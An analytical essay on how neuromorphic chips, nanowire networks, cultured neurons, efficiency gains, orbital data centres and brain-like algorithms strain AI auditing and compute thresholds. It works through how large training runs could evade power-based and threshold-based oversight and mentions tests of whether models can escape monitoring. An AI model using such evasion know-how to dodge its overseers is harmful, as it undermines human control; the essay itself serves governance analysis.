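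Another of their starting points is NeuroBench, a set of benchmarks from a consortium of academic and industrial laboratories. It covers tasks, models and hardware platforms, and reports energy and delay alongside accuracy. Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy used per output. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to classify one handwritten digit, against 10 to 30 millijoules for a graphics processor. But a digit classifier is equally harmless on both, so the figure is a better guide to electricity costs than to risk.

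### What digital chips allow

Kashif and colleagues' main example is a 3-billion-parameter language model that ran on NorthPole, a brain-inspired IBM chip. Sixteen NorthPole cards produced 28,356 tokens a second at 42 watts per card, about 73 times the output per watt of an Nvidia H100. The comparison favors NorthPole because it processed requests in batches of 28, while the H100 processed them one at a time, which uses more energy per token.

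More importantly, the model was a conventional transformer with fixed 4-bit weights. Those weights fill about 1.5 gigabytes, and anyone with the file could copy them, test them or run them on another machine. So the example shows that NorthPole is efficient, but not that neuromorphic systems are unauditable.

The same is true of the other large models on neuromorphic hardware. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) describes earlier work that ran a language model on several Loihi 2 chips and used up to ten times less energy than small graphics processors. Each of the model's weights had one of three values, which takes 1.58 bits. The digital designs described in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) can either run weights from earlier training or update them with a learning engine on the chip. Developers can therefore choose whether a digital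 chip learns in use, and a regulator could ask them to leave learning off.

Engineers can also read the weights when learning is on. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) describes how Loihi 2 stores them in ordinary digital memory, with at most 8 bits each. Its cores wait for one another at the end of every time step, which gives testers a natural point to stop. Each core has up to 160 kilobytes of memory for weights and neuron states, and each chip has 128 cores. The largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152 chips (Smolaks, 2025, *Emerging tech*), so a full copy of the memory in all its cores would take about 24 gigabytes, less than many phones can store.

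| System | Design | Scale | What testers could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital | 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips | Weights and neuron states |
| SpiNNaker 2 (Dresden) | Digital | 5 million processor cores | Weights and neuron states |
| NorthPole (IBM) | Digital, for conventional networks | 16 cards in one server | Fixed weights |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg) | Mixed analog and digital | 512 neurons, about 130,000 synapses | Analog states only by measuring them |

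A useful copy has to include the membrane potentials as well as the weights, since the potentials carry the effects of earlier inputs. When part of a chip fails, the usual remedy is to copy the affected neurons' weights and potentials to a healthy core. Cao and colleagues propose leaving the data where it is and letting a healthy core read it, do the arithmetic and write the results back. In their simulation of a 1,024-core chip, every affected neuron kept working even with half the cores faulty and 92% of the memory full. If a chip can make this data available for repairs, it could also make it available to auditors.

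The tools for reading weights are less convenient than the hardware would allow. According to a reply on a developers' forum, *Probe weights with Loihi simulator*, users of the first Loihi could fetch the weights at the end of a run but needed custom code to get them at every step. Other systems make this easier. For example, UC San Diego's *Reading and Writing Synapses* documents commands that read or change a single connection.

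Kashif and colleagues' claim about monitoring a chip while it runs is better supported. In *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (2026), researchers using SpiNNaker 2 could stream about 270 spikes per millisecond to an outside computer. If neurons fire ten times a second on average, that is enough to follow 27,000 of them, a tiny part of a billion-neuron system. Exact replay can also fail. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026) points out that spikes that travel through several cores may arrive after unpredictable delays. However, waiting for every core at the end of each step prevents small delays from changing the result.

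Interpretation is also harder, because a researcher has to work out what the timing of the spikes means. This is easy in the Loihi 2 classifier, because its designers chose the code. A prototype with match y fires at step (V_th − y)/β, rounded up, where V_th is the firing threshold and β is the amount the prototype's potential rises per step. With V_th = 1 and β = 0.05, a match of 0.9 produces a spike after 2 steps and a match of 0.6 after 8. When a network learns its code in training, nobody knows the code in advance. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) calls interpretability "exceedingly difficult" in spiking networks for this reason. It lists several research efforts on the problem, and its own approach splits a decision among independent expert networks so that each can be examined alone.

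### Networks of nanowires

Kashif and colleagues' description fits nanowire networks much better than it fits Loihi. To make a nanowire network, researchers put a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface and let the wires settle at random, so every network is different. Where two wires cross, current can build or dissolve a thin metal bridge, so the strength of each junction depends on the signals that have passed through it.

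Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, considered whether nanowire networks could produce dangerous AI. One worry was that the networks could be cheap to make. They may not need the clean rooms and precise lithography of ordinary chips, so hobbyists might one day make them from kits, and governments would find it harder to monitor who was building AI. But the networks' memory was mostly short-term, they had few inputs and outputs, and nobody could train them by controlling their junctions. The accompanying summary concludes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from standard chips, because standard chips attract far more investment and nanowire devices are still difficult to manufacture.

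That judgement has held up. In *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, published later in 2023, Zhu, Lilak and colleagues fed handwritten digits into a nanowire device as voltage pulses and identified 93.4% of them correctly. The device transformed the signals, but the learned weights were in an ordinary digital layer outside it. That layer had about 39,000 weights (five output channels × 784 readings per channel × ten possible digits), all easy to save.

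*Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which a memristive network itself learns through repeated stimulation and feedback. The paper still lists as open questions how many patterns such a network can store and how much energy it would use on practical tasks. Investment has also been limited. Smolaks expects neuromorphic computing in general to reach wide use between 2030 and 2040, and reports that IBM has no plans to sell NorthPole. Rain AI, a start-up from which OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of neuromorphic hardware, ran out of funding before it delivered any.

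If nanowire networks did become powerful, they would be hard to audit. Zhu and colleagues used a device with 16 electrodes, which lets a tester measure resistance between 120 pairs. Such networks typically contain thousands of wires and even more junctions, so many different internal states would fit the same 120 measurements. A tester also might not be able to reset the network. Junctions relax within seconds, but a strong current can break a wire and permanently alter the paths through the network, a change that Caravelli and colleagues identify as a source of long-term memory.

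A stability audit would also be difficult, because these networks seem to process information best near a transition between low and high conductance. There, small differences between starting states can grow exponentially, roughly as e^(λt) with λ > 0. Requiring a wide stability margin might sacrifice some of the performance that made the device attractive.

### Living neurons as hardware

Cultured neurons combine all these difficulties. The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published in 2022 as *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected the chip to a simplified version of Pong. The place and rate of electrical pulses indicated the ball's position, and the activity of other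 parts of the culture moved the paddle.

The researchers couldn't reward the neurons in any ordinary sense, so they relied on a theory that neurons adjust their activity to make their inputs more predictable. The culture received a short, regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Rallies grew longer between the first five minutes of a session and the next fifteen in cultures that received this feedback, but not in control cultures that received none. The improvement was modest, and the cultures still missed often.

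The title of Kagan and colleagues' paper caused most of the argument. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Fuat Balcı and colleagues (2023) replied that the results did not support such terms. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is a much weaker claim than most readers would take from the title. For auditing, the important evidence is that feedback changed the cultures' activity, and this doesn't depend on whether the cultures are called sentient.

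Researchers can now buy or rent similar systems. Cortical Labs began selling the CL1 in 2025 for about $35,000, and says its life support keeps neurons alive for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to brain organoids, which are small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan et al., 2024) describes organoids that each have about 10,000 neurons and eight electrodes and live for up to about 100 days. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (Cai et al., 2023), a trained digital layer read an organoid's output, much as in Zhu and colleagues' work with nanowires. The system identified speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels with about 78% accuracy.

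Nobody can copy what such a culture has learned. Its knowledge is stored largely in the strengths of the connections between its neurons, but electrodes detect only the electrical activity of nearby cells. An organoid with eight electrodes has more than a thousand neurons per electrode. Mapping the connections in detail involves slicing the tissue, which kills it. Even with a perfect map, a tester could not make a second specimen, because no instrument can set millions of living connections to chosen strengths.

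Resetting fails for a related reason. A drug can silence the neurons for a while, but it doesn't return their connections to an earlier state. Technicians can freeze stem cells and later grow another culture with the same genes, but its neurons will be wired differently.

Testers therefore have to treat cultures more like laboratory animals than software. If 59 cultures made in the same way all pass a test, testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such cultures would pass. They can say much less about any particular culture, which keeps changing during and after the test. Giving one culture 4,000 trials of 20 minutes each would take 56 days, more than half the life of an organoid that lives 100 days.

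For now the weakness of these audits matters little, because the systems are tiny. A culture of 800,000 neurons has about one hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. It also depends completely on life support, so an operator who dislikes its behaviour can disconnect it. Without a way to copy its learned state, it can't spread as software can.

Larger neuron cultures would raise the question of whether they can suffer, which could limit testing before anyone had answered it. Safety testers usually want to stress a system many times to find rare failures. An ethics committee that thought a culture might have bad experiences could restrict the number or intensity of those trials, as committees already do for animals, and testers would then be more likely to miss the rarest failures.

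## Counting and controlling compute when the chips change

A regulator has to find an AI system before anyone can audit it. Compute governance finds systems by tracking hardware, on the assumption that a dangerous system needs a lot of it. Brain-inspired chips and neuron cultures are currently too small to test that assumption, but new hardware could eventually make a large training run easier to hide, harder to measure, or possible without the usual suppliers.

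Sastry and colleagues make the case for governing compute by comparing it with the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model at almost no cost, but a chip is an object that somebody has to make, ship and plug in. They give compute four properties:

1. It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
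2. It is excludable, because suppliers and governments can keep physical chips away from particular users.
3. It is quantifiable, because people can easily measure, report and verify computing power.
4. Its supply chain is concentrated. A few firms dominate chip design, manufacturing and EUV lithography, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest features on a chip.

The paper lists hardware progress among the things that could make compute governance less effective, along with evasion and "decoupling", in which a country builds its own supply chain. It recommends that governments periodically review which technologies they control and leave small-scale computing alone. These recommendations conflict if hardware improves a great deal, because a future machine no larger than those ignored today might be able to train a frontier model.

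### Thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold that counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Developers of models above the threshold must report critical safety incidents involving those models within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of these models. Reporting is voluntary for models below the threshold, even if a model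 just above it would have to be reported for the same accident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The revoked executive order also required reports on any computing cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A developer willing to wait 100 days could have used fewer than a third as many chips and stayed under the cluster reporting threshold, although it would still have had to report the model.

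### Operations that are not floating-point

The EU counts only floating-point operations, calculations on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. A network trained entirely in whole-number arithmetic would in principle have a count of zero. This gap is probably manageable, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. California closed the gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

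Neither law adjusts for precision. A multiplication of two 4-bit numbers counts as much as one of two 16-bit numbers, though it needs a much smaller circuit. Vladimir Nesov points out in a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that Nvidia's 2026 chip generation, Rubin, is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. On older chips the ratio was usually two. Developers who move to lower precision can therefore reach a threshold sooner with the same machines, and two runs with equal counts may use quite different amounts of hardware. US export controls already partly account for precision by rating chips on their operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits.

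Analog chips multiply and add with electric currents, so their operations are arguably neither integer nor floating-point. A regulator could simply define a digital equivalent, such as about 524,000 operations per step for a 512-by-512 grid of memory devices. This approach would work for any chip that does the same algebra as a digital one, including photonic chips.

Spiking chips are harder to regulate with a compute threshold because they do work only when a unit fires. If one unit in fifty fires at each step, the chip does about a fiftieth of the additions that a conventional network of the same size would need. A threshold set for conventional networks would then allow a spiking network to be roughly fifty times larger, or to train for roughly fifty times as long. Nobody has trained a spiking model large enough to find out whether the extra size would make it more capable.

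There is no obvious way to convert what a tangle of nanowires or a dish of neurons does into a number of operations. Counting the operations needed to simulate the device would give an enormous figure even if the device did nothing useful. It makes more sense to count the operations a digital network would need to match the device's performance. But that requires testing what the device can do, and a regulator with good tests might not need the count.

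### The power a training run needs

Inspectors can look for large training runs by looking for the electricity they use. The average power is

P = C / (T × η),

where C is the training compute, T is the duration in seconds and η is the number of useful operations per joule.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 1.16 × 10^19 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, roughly 40% of its 16-bit peak, and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips and 41 megawatts, as much electricity as about 34,000 average American homes use.

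Rubin changes these figures considerably. Nvidia rates each chip at about 4 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that training again achieves 40% of the peak and that each chip uses 3 kilowatts, including its share of the facility's other power use.

| Chip | Arithmetic | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
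| H100 | 16-bit | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 7,200 | 22 MW |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 1,700 | 5 MW |
| Hypothetical, 100 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency | Any | Depends on the chip | 0.4 MW |

Four years of better chips roughly halved the power needed for a 16-bit training run, and changing the number format on the newer chip cut it by another factor of four. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an 8-bit run on Rubin would need about 165 chips. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so the run would fit in three racks. It would use half a megawatt, which is already so little that monitoring power is a poor way to find it.

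A developer can also hide a run by spreading it over more time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because the developer could instead start later with better chips and algorithms. Over nine months, the 41-megawatt run would need only about 15 megawatts, and the hypothetical one about 0.15 megawatts.

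At 0.4 megawatts, a training run would use no more electricity than a few hundred homes, and an operator could hide it in many ordinary commercial buildings. Even at 41 megawatts, an inspector can tell from the power use only that a building is busy. To learn whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, the inspector needs records from the operator or access to the machines.

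### How near a hundredfold gain is

Physical limits leave plenty of room for chips to become more energy-efficient. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. The H100 in the example uses about 3.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would be using about a million times the minimum.

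Engineering is much further behind. The best of IBM's analog speech-recognition chips performed 12.4 trillion operations per joule. Rubin's rated 8-bit peak is roughly 8 to 10 trillion for the chip alone, so analog chips, the most natural candidate for a big jump in efficiency, are about level with the digital chips already on sale. The analog chips were also running networks that had already been trained. A hundredfold gain would help someone hide a training run only if it applied to training, and so far engineers have trained only tiny networks on analog devices.

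If efficiency doubled every two years, a hundredfold gain would take about 13 years, leaving plenty of time to rewrite a law. A sudden jump would be more dangerous, because inspectors would keep looking for big power lines after some developers no longer needed them.

### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space would need no connection to the electricity grid. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a group of up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. According to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. At least eight other companies, four of them American, have similar plans, but the FCC has approved only SpaceX's.

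These machines will be easy to see. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres and their altitude as 500 to 1,002 kilometres. From directly below the lowest orbit, a 70-metre satellite spans about 29 seconds of arc, a little less than Jupiter usually does, and an amateur telescope can pick out far smaller details. Solar power also makes them easy to spot, because it requires large panels. If the panels convert 30% of sunlight into electricity, generating 41 megawatts takes about 100,000 square metres of them, or some fourteen football pitches.

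Inspection is the harder problem. Inspectors can't visit a satellite in orbit to check its chips, and a government would struggle to seize one whose owner ignored an order. The owner also controls the radio and laser links that carry the satellite's data. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so other governments would depend on that country's cooperation. The FCC's licence is unlikely to help, since the agency considers even the effect on astronomy outside its jurisdiction. However, governments still control who launches, and few companies can launch satellites by the thousand. A rule requiring operators to fit chips with some means of remote verification would have to apply before launch.

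### Where the chips come from

Excluding someone from AI hardware works only if they can't get it elsewhere. At present, the most advanced chips depend on EUV machines, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines that chipmakers use in production.

Manufacturers can make fairly advanced chips without EUV. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light, and they can print finer features than one exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times. The Chinese company SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips this way since about 2022. The method takes more steps and spoils more chips, and the finished chips use more energy than the best foreign ones. If they needed three times as much energy per operation as an H100, the 10^26 run would use about 120 megawatts instead of 41. A country that gets around the supply-chain controls by using older equipment therefore becomes easier for inspectors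 to detect, at least until its chips become as efficient.

Some of the new designs don't need the finest features. IBM made its analog speech chips with a 14-nanometre process that was already old. The densest analog chip described earlier, from IBM and Micron, uses 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and laptops, which packs in more data by stacking layers of memory cells instead of shrinking the cells. Factories make it without EUV. Light-based chips carry signals in channels hundreds of nanometres wide, which older equipment can easily make. If analog or light-based chips became good at training large networks, export controls on EUV machines would do little to stop their production.

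Such a change would weaken one control point, but the hardware would still be hard to produce. Only about half a dozen companies make most of the world's flash memory, and one of them, YMTC, is Chinese. A factory for any of these chips costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so governments would have time to notice it. Hardware that needs no clean room, such as nanowire networks, would be the exception if it ever became useful for large models.

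New lithography could also appear outside ASML's supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In the United States, a start-up called Substrate announced in October 2025 that it was developing X-ray lithography. A prototype is still far from a machine that prints chips reliably all day, and ASML took many years to get from one to the other. The Chinese project matters more for export controls because it would help the country they mainly target.

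### Better algorithms came first

Advances inside machine learning have caused problems for the threshold sooner than advances outside it. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit its own pace.

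Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, including some of the most capable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. But the disclosure covers post-training as well as pretraining, as backslashN points out, so the figures aren't low because they leave out reinforcement learning. Under California's law, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however well it performs.

The LessWrong discussion is about how this affects international agreements. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their algorithms. Publishing was supposed to be safe because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use the algorithms dangerously. If small clusters are enough, publishing helps people nobody is monitoring. Another contributor concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that everything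 depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If one of the stronger Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods need a third as many, matching it would still take 10^26. Those numbers are guesses, but the argument is sound, and the same calculation applies to more efficient chips.

Gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. Suppose better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with 1/a of the compute, and better chips perform h times as many operations per joule. The energy for the run then falls by a factor of a × h. An outside development that looks harmless by itself, such as a tenfold gain in chip efficiency, would cut the power needed in the 41-megawatt example to about 4 megawatts. If algorithms had also improved tenfold by then, the run would need only about 0.4 megawatts.

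Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason longer about each question, which uses compute that the legal count excludes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* plots benchmark scores against the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models generated to reach them. Extra tokens brought smaller and smaller gains, and some models scored much higher than others with the same number of tokens. The paper concludes that training compute still limits total capability. So hardware that let models reason for much longer would help a weak model, but probably wouldn't turn it into a strong one.

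### Large developers gain too

The usual reply to worries about efficiency is that everyone benefits from it. If chips become ten times better, a company with 100,000 of them and a group with 1,000 can both do ten times as much as before, so the company stays a hundred times ahead. It will probably discover each new danger first, and can then use its stronger models to prepare defences.

The large companies haven't responded to greater efficiency by buying less compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million in all of 2023, but almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's explanation that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Regulators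 can therefore still learn a lot about which companies could be at the frontier from total computing capacity, even when they can learn little from the size of one training run.

But a lead over others doesn't prevent a small group from reaching a fixed level of danger. If the group has 1/R of the leader's compute, and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

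t = ln R / ln g

years. Assume R is 100, chips improve by 40% a year and algorithms by a factor of three. With better chips alone, the group catches up after about 14 years. Better algorithms alone take about 4.2 years, and the two together about 3.2. On these assumptions ordinary hardware progress removes a year of warning. A sudden hundredfold gain, if the group could buy the new chips, would remove all of it.

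### Changing the threshold or replacing it

Legislators can lower the compute threshold. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would put costs on smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that the figure is about one hundredth of the 10^27 associated with leading models. The objection is much weaker if the rule also has a revenue test, as California's does. However, a revenue test would exempt a small group with unusually efficient hardware, and new chips might create such groups.

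Regulators could also set thresholds by spending. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of compute. It would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year and have at least one model that cost $5 million or more. Spending can be measured the same way for a digital chip, an analog chip or a dish of neurons, so this avoids the problem of defining an operation. But efficiency gains could still bring a large training run under the thresholds. At $2 per chip-hour, the H100 run costs about $140 million. If costs fell a hundredfold, the same run would cost $1.4 million, which is below both limits.

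Capability tests measure what regulators care about, and they work the same way on any hardware, as long as the system can answer questions. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes combining several measures: tests of general ability, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building new AI. Independent evaluators would have access inside the companies. California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing during training as well as before release.

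Pretraining loss is one candidate test, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit based on it would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rather than the company's more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had the better loss (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also worries that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. To make its score on an ability index look worse, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

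Tests have their own weaknesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluator METR, warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained, and a regulator has to know that it exists.

California will have to weigh these trade-offs soon, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple, and outsiders can verify it fairly well with today's chips. Developers can also apply it before training starts, which they can't do with capability tests. The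 department could keep a compute threshold as an early trigger and add tests to catch models that fall below it, but the threshold would need a conversion for analog and spiking chips before developers start using them at scale.

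## If neuroscience finds how the brain learns

Better algorithms have already reduced the compute an AI system needs. The human brain suggests that they could reduce it much further, since a person becomes a competent adult after only about twenty years of experience. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain learns, programmers could implement the same method in software, and the resulting system might fall below compute thresholds.

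Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects the method to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out large projects without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue. He thinks language models will never be able to do this.

### From the cortex to a gaming computer

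Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that start with random connections and learn from experience. Some good evidence supports this. When neuroscientists rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed responses to visual patterns.

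*Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) disputes the idea that one uniform method explains intelligence. It divides vertebrates into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) and argues that each has a different architecture for passing feedback through the brain. On this view, an enlarged rodent brain would not become a human one. Part of the evidence is that the density of ion channels in the cortex follows one scaling rule in nine of ten mammal species. Humans are the exception, with fewer channels than the rule predicts, and Wack thinks this frees energy for long-distance connections. If so, anyone copying the brain would need its wiring plan as well as its learning rule. That is a bigger job, but the size of the wiring plan is limited because the genome has to specify it too.

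Byrnes thinks the brain's learning method is fairly simple, mainly because the genome is small. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 780 megabytes, and it has to describe the rest of the body as well. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections. Byrnes adds that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming and rockets without further changes to their design. However, the size of the genome only limits how long the algorithm can be. A short algorithm can still be very hard to find, and 780 megabytes is a lot of code by programmers' standards.

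Nobody yet knows how the brain learns. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations built on those theories are toy models. A connectome, or complete wiring map, wouldn't explain learning by itself, because it shows the connections at one moment and not the rule that changes them.

Neuroscience gave AI some of its founding ideas. For example, convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, borrow from studies of the visual cortex in cats. Recent neuroscience's contribution to the leading models of 2026 is much harder to identify. The transformer came from research on machine translation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) presents the brain's variety of cells as a possible source of future improvements to AI. Companies may have borrowed more from neuroscience than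 they have published, but the public record gives little sign that neuroscientists are close to a method that would replace language models.

Byrnes expects rapid progress once somebody understands the method. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, although he thinks researchers would in practice use at least ten or so data-centre chips. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train one. He also expects that very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, would turn a seemingly irrelevant system into a superintelligence, which would figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast built around language models, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

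His number is small because language models become useful early by imitating text, whereas a system that learns from scratch can do almost nothing impressive until its method works. He compares it to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going well past that level took little more. On this account, a government that waited for an impressive demonstration would have at most two years to respond, and possibly no time at all.

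### Twenty years of experience in FLOP

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. One of his methods counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a spike passes through each of them 0.1 to 1 times a second. If software needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the brain's rate is

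(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 6.3 × 10^23 operations by the age of twenty. That is a sixteenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. The table shows the total number of operations across the range, and how many H100 chips would be needed to do them in 100 days. As in the earlier training examples, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

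| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Twenty years (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 2 | $9,000 |
| 10^14 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 18 | $90,000 |
| 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 180 | $900,000 |
| 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 18,000 | $90 million |

Only the top of the range passes any threshold, and it passes only the EU's. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the chips would use about 250 kilowatts, probably too little for inspectors to notice.

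Byrnes argues for a lower rate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He prefers estimates of 10^14 synapses and one operation per spike, which give 10^14 FLOP/s. He treats this as a very cautious upper limit, because programmers would implement the brain's method directly instead of simulating neurons. Exact simulation can take far more computing power. To reproduce the Super Nintendo games console perfectly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer, with a thousand times the console's clock speed, but 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s ran the same games well enough to play.

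Byrnes thinks a researcher with a single gaming card might need "many months" for training. The card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, so his upper limit of 6.3 × 10^22 operations would take it 24 years. To finish in ten months, the method would have to use about a thirtieth of that compute. That is possible, but a few hundred data-centre chips is a better figure for planning, and it is still few enough to be worrying.

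### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission from the central estimate of 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP is evolution, which tuned the brain's layout, learning rates and drives over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes accepts that some tuning matters but thinks a small team could redo it by trial and error. A thousand failed full-length training runs at the central estimate would use 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than either threshold. But the laws count each model's training compute separately, so regulators might never learn of the total.

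The calculation also assumes that software would learn as much from twenty years of experience as a person does. Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of twenty takes about 20 times as much brain compute as one year of the engineer's work. Training an AI may take several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year, according to an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that Byrnes thinks comes from extrapolating language models. If the multiple were 300 million, a system that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 10^31 FLOP of training, a hundred thousand times the higher threshold. So a brain-like method would escape compute governance only if it also learned from as little experience as the brain does.

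Memory could also raise the hardware requirement. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of learned information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than a gaming card holds, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. If software instead needed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, it would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, suggests about 1,000 processors for this reason.

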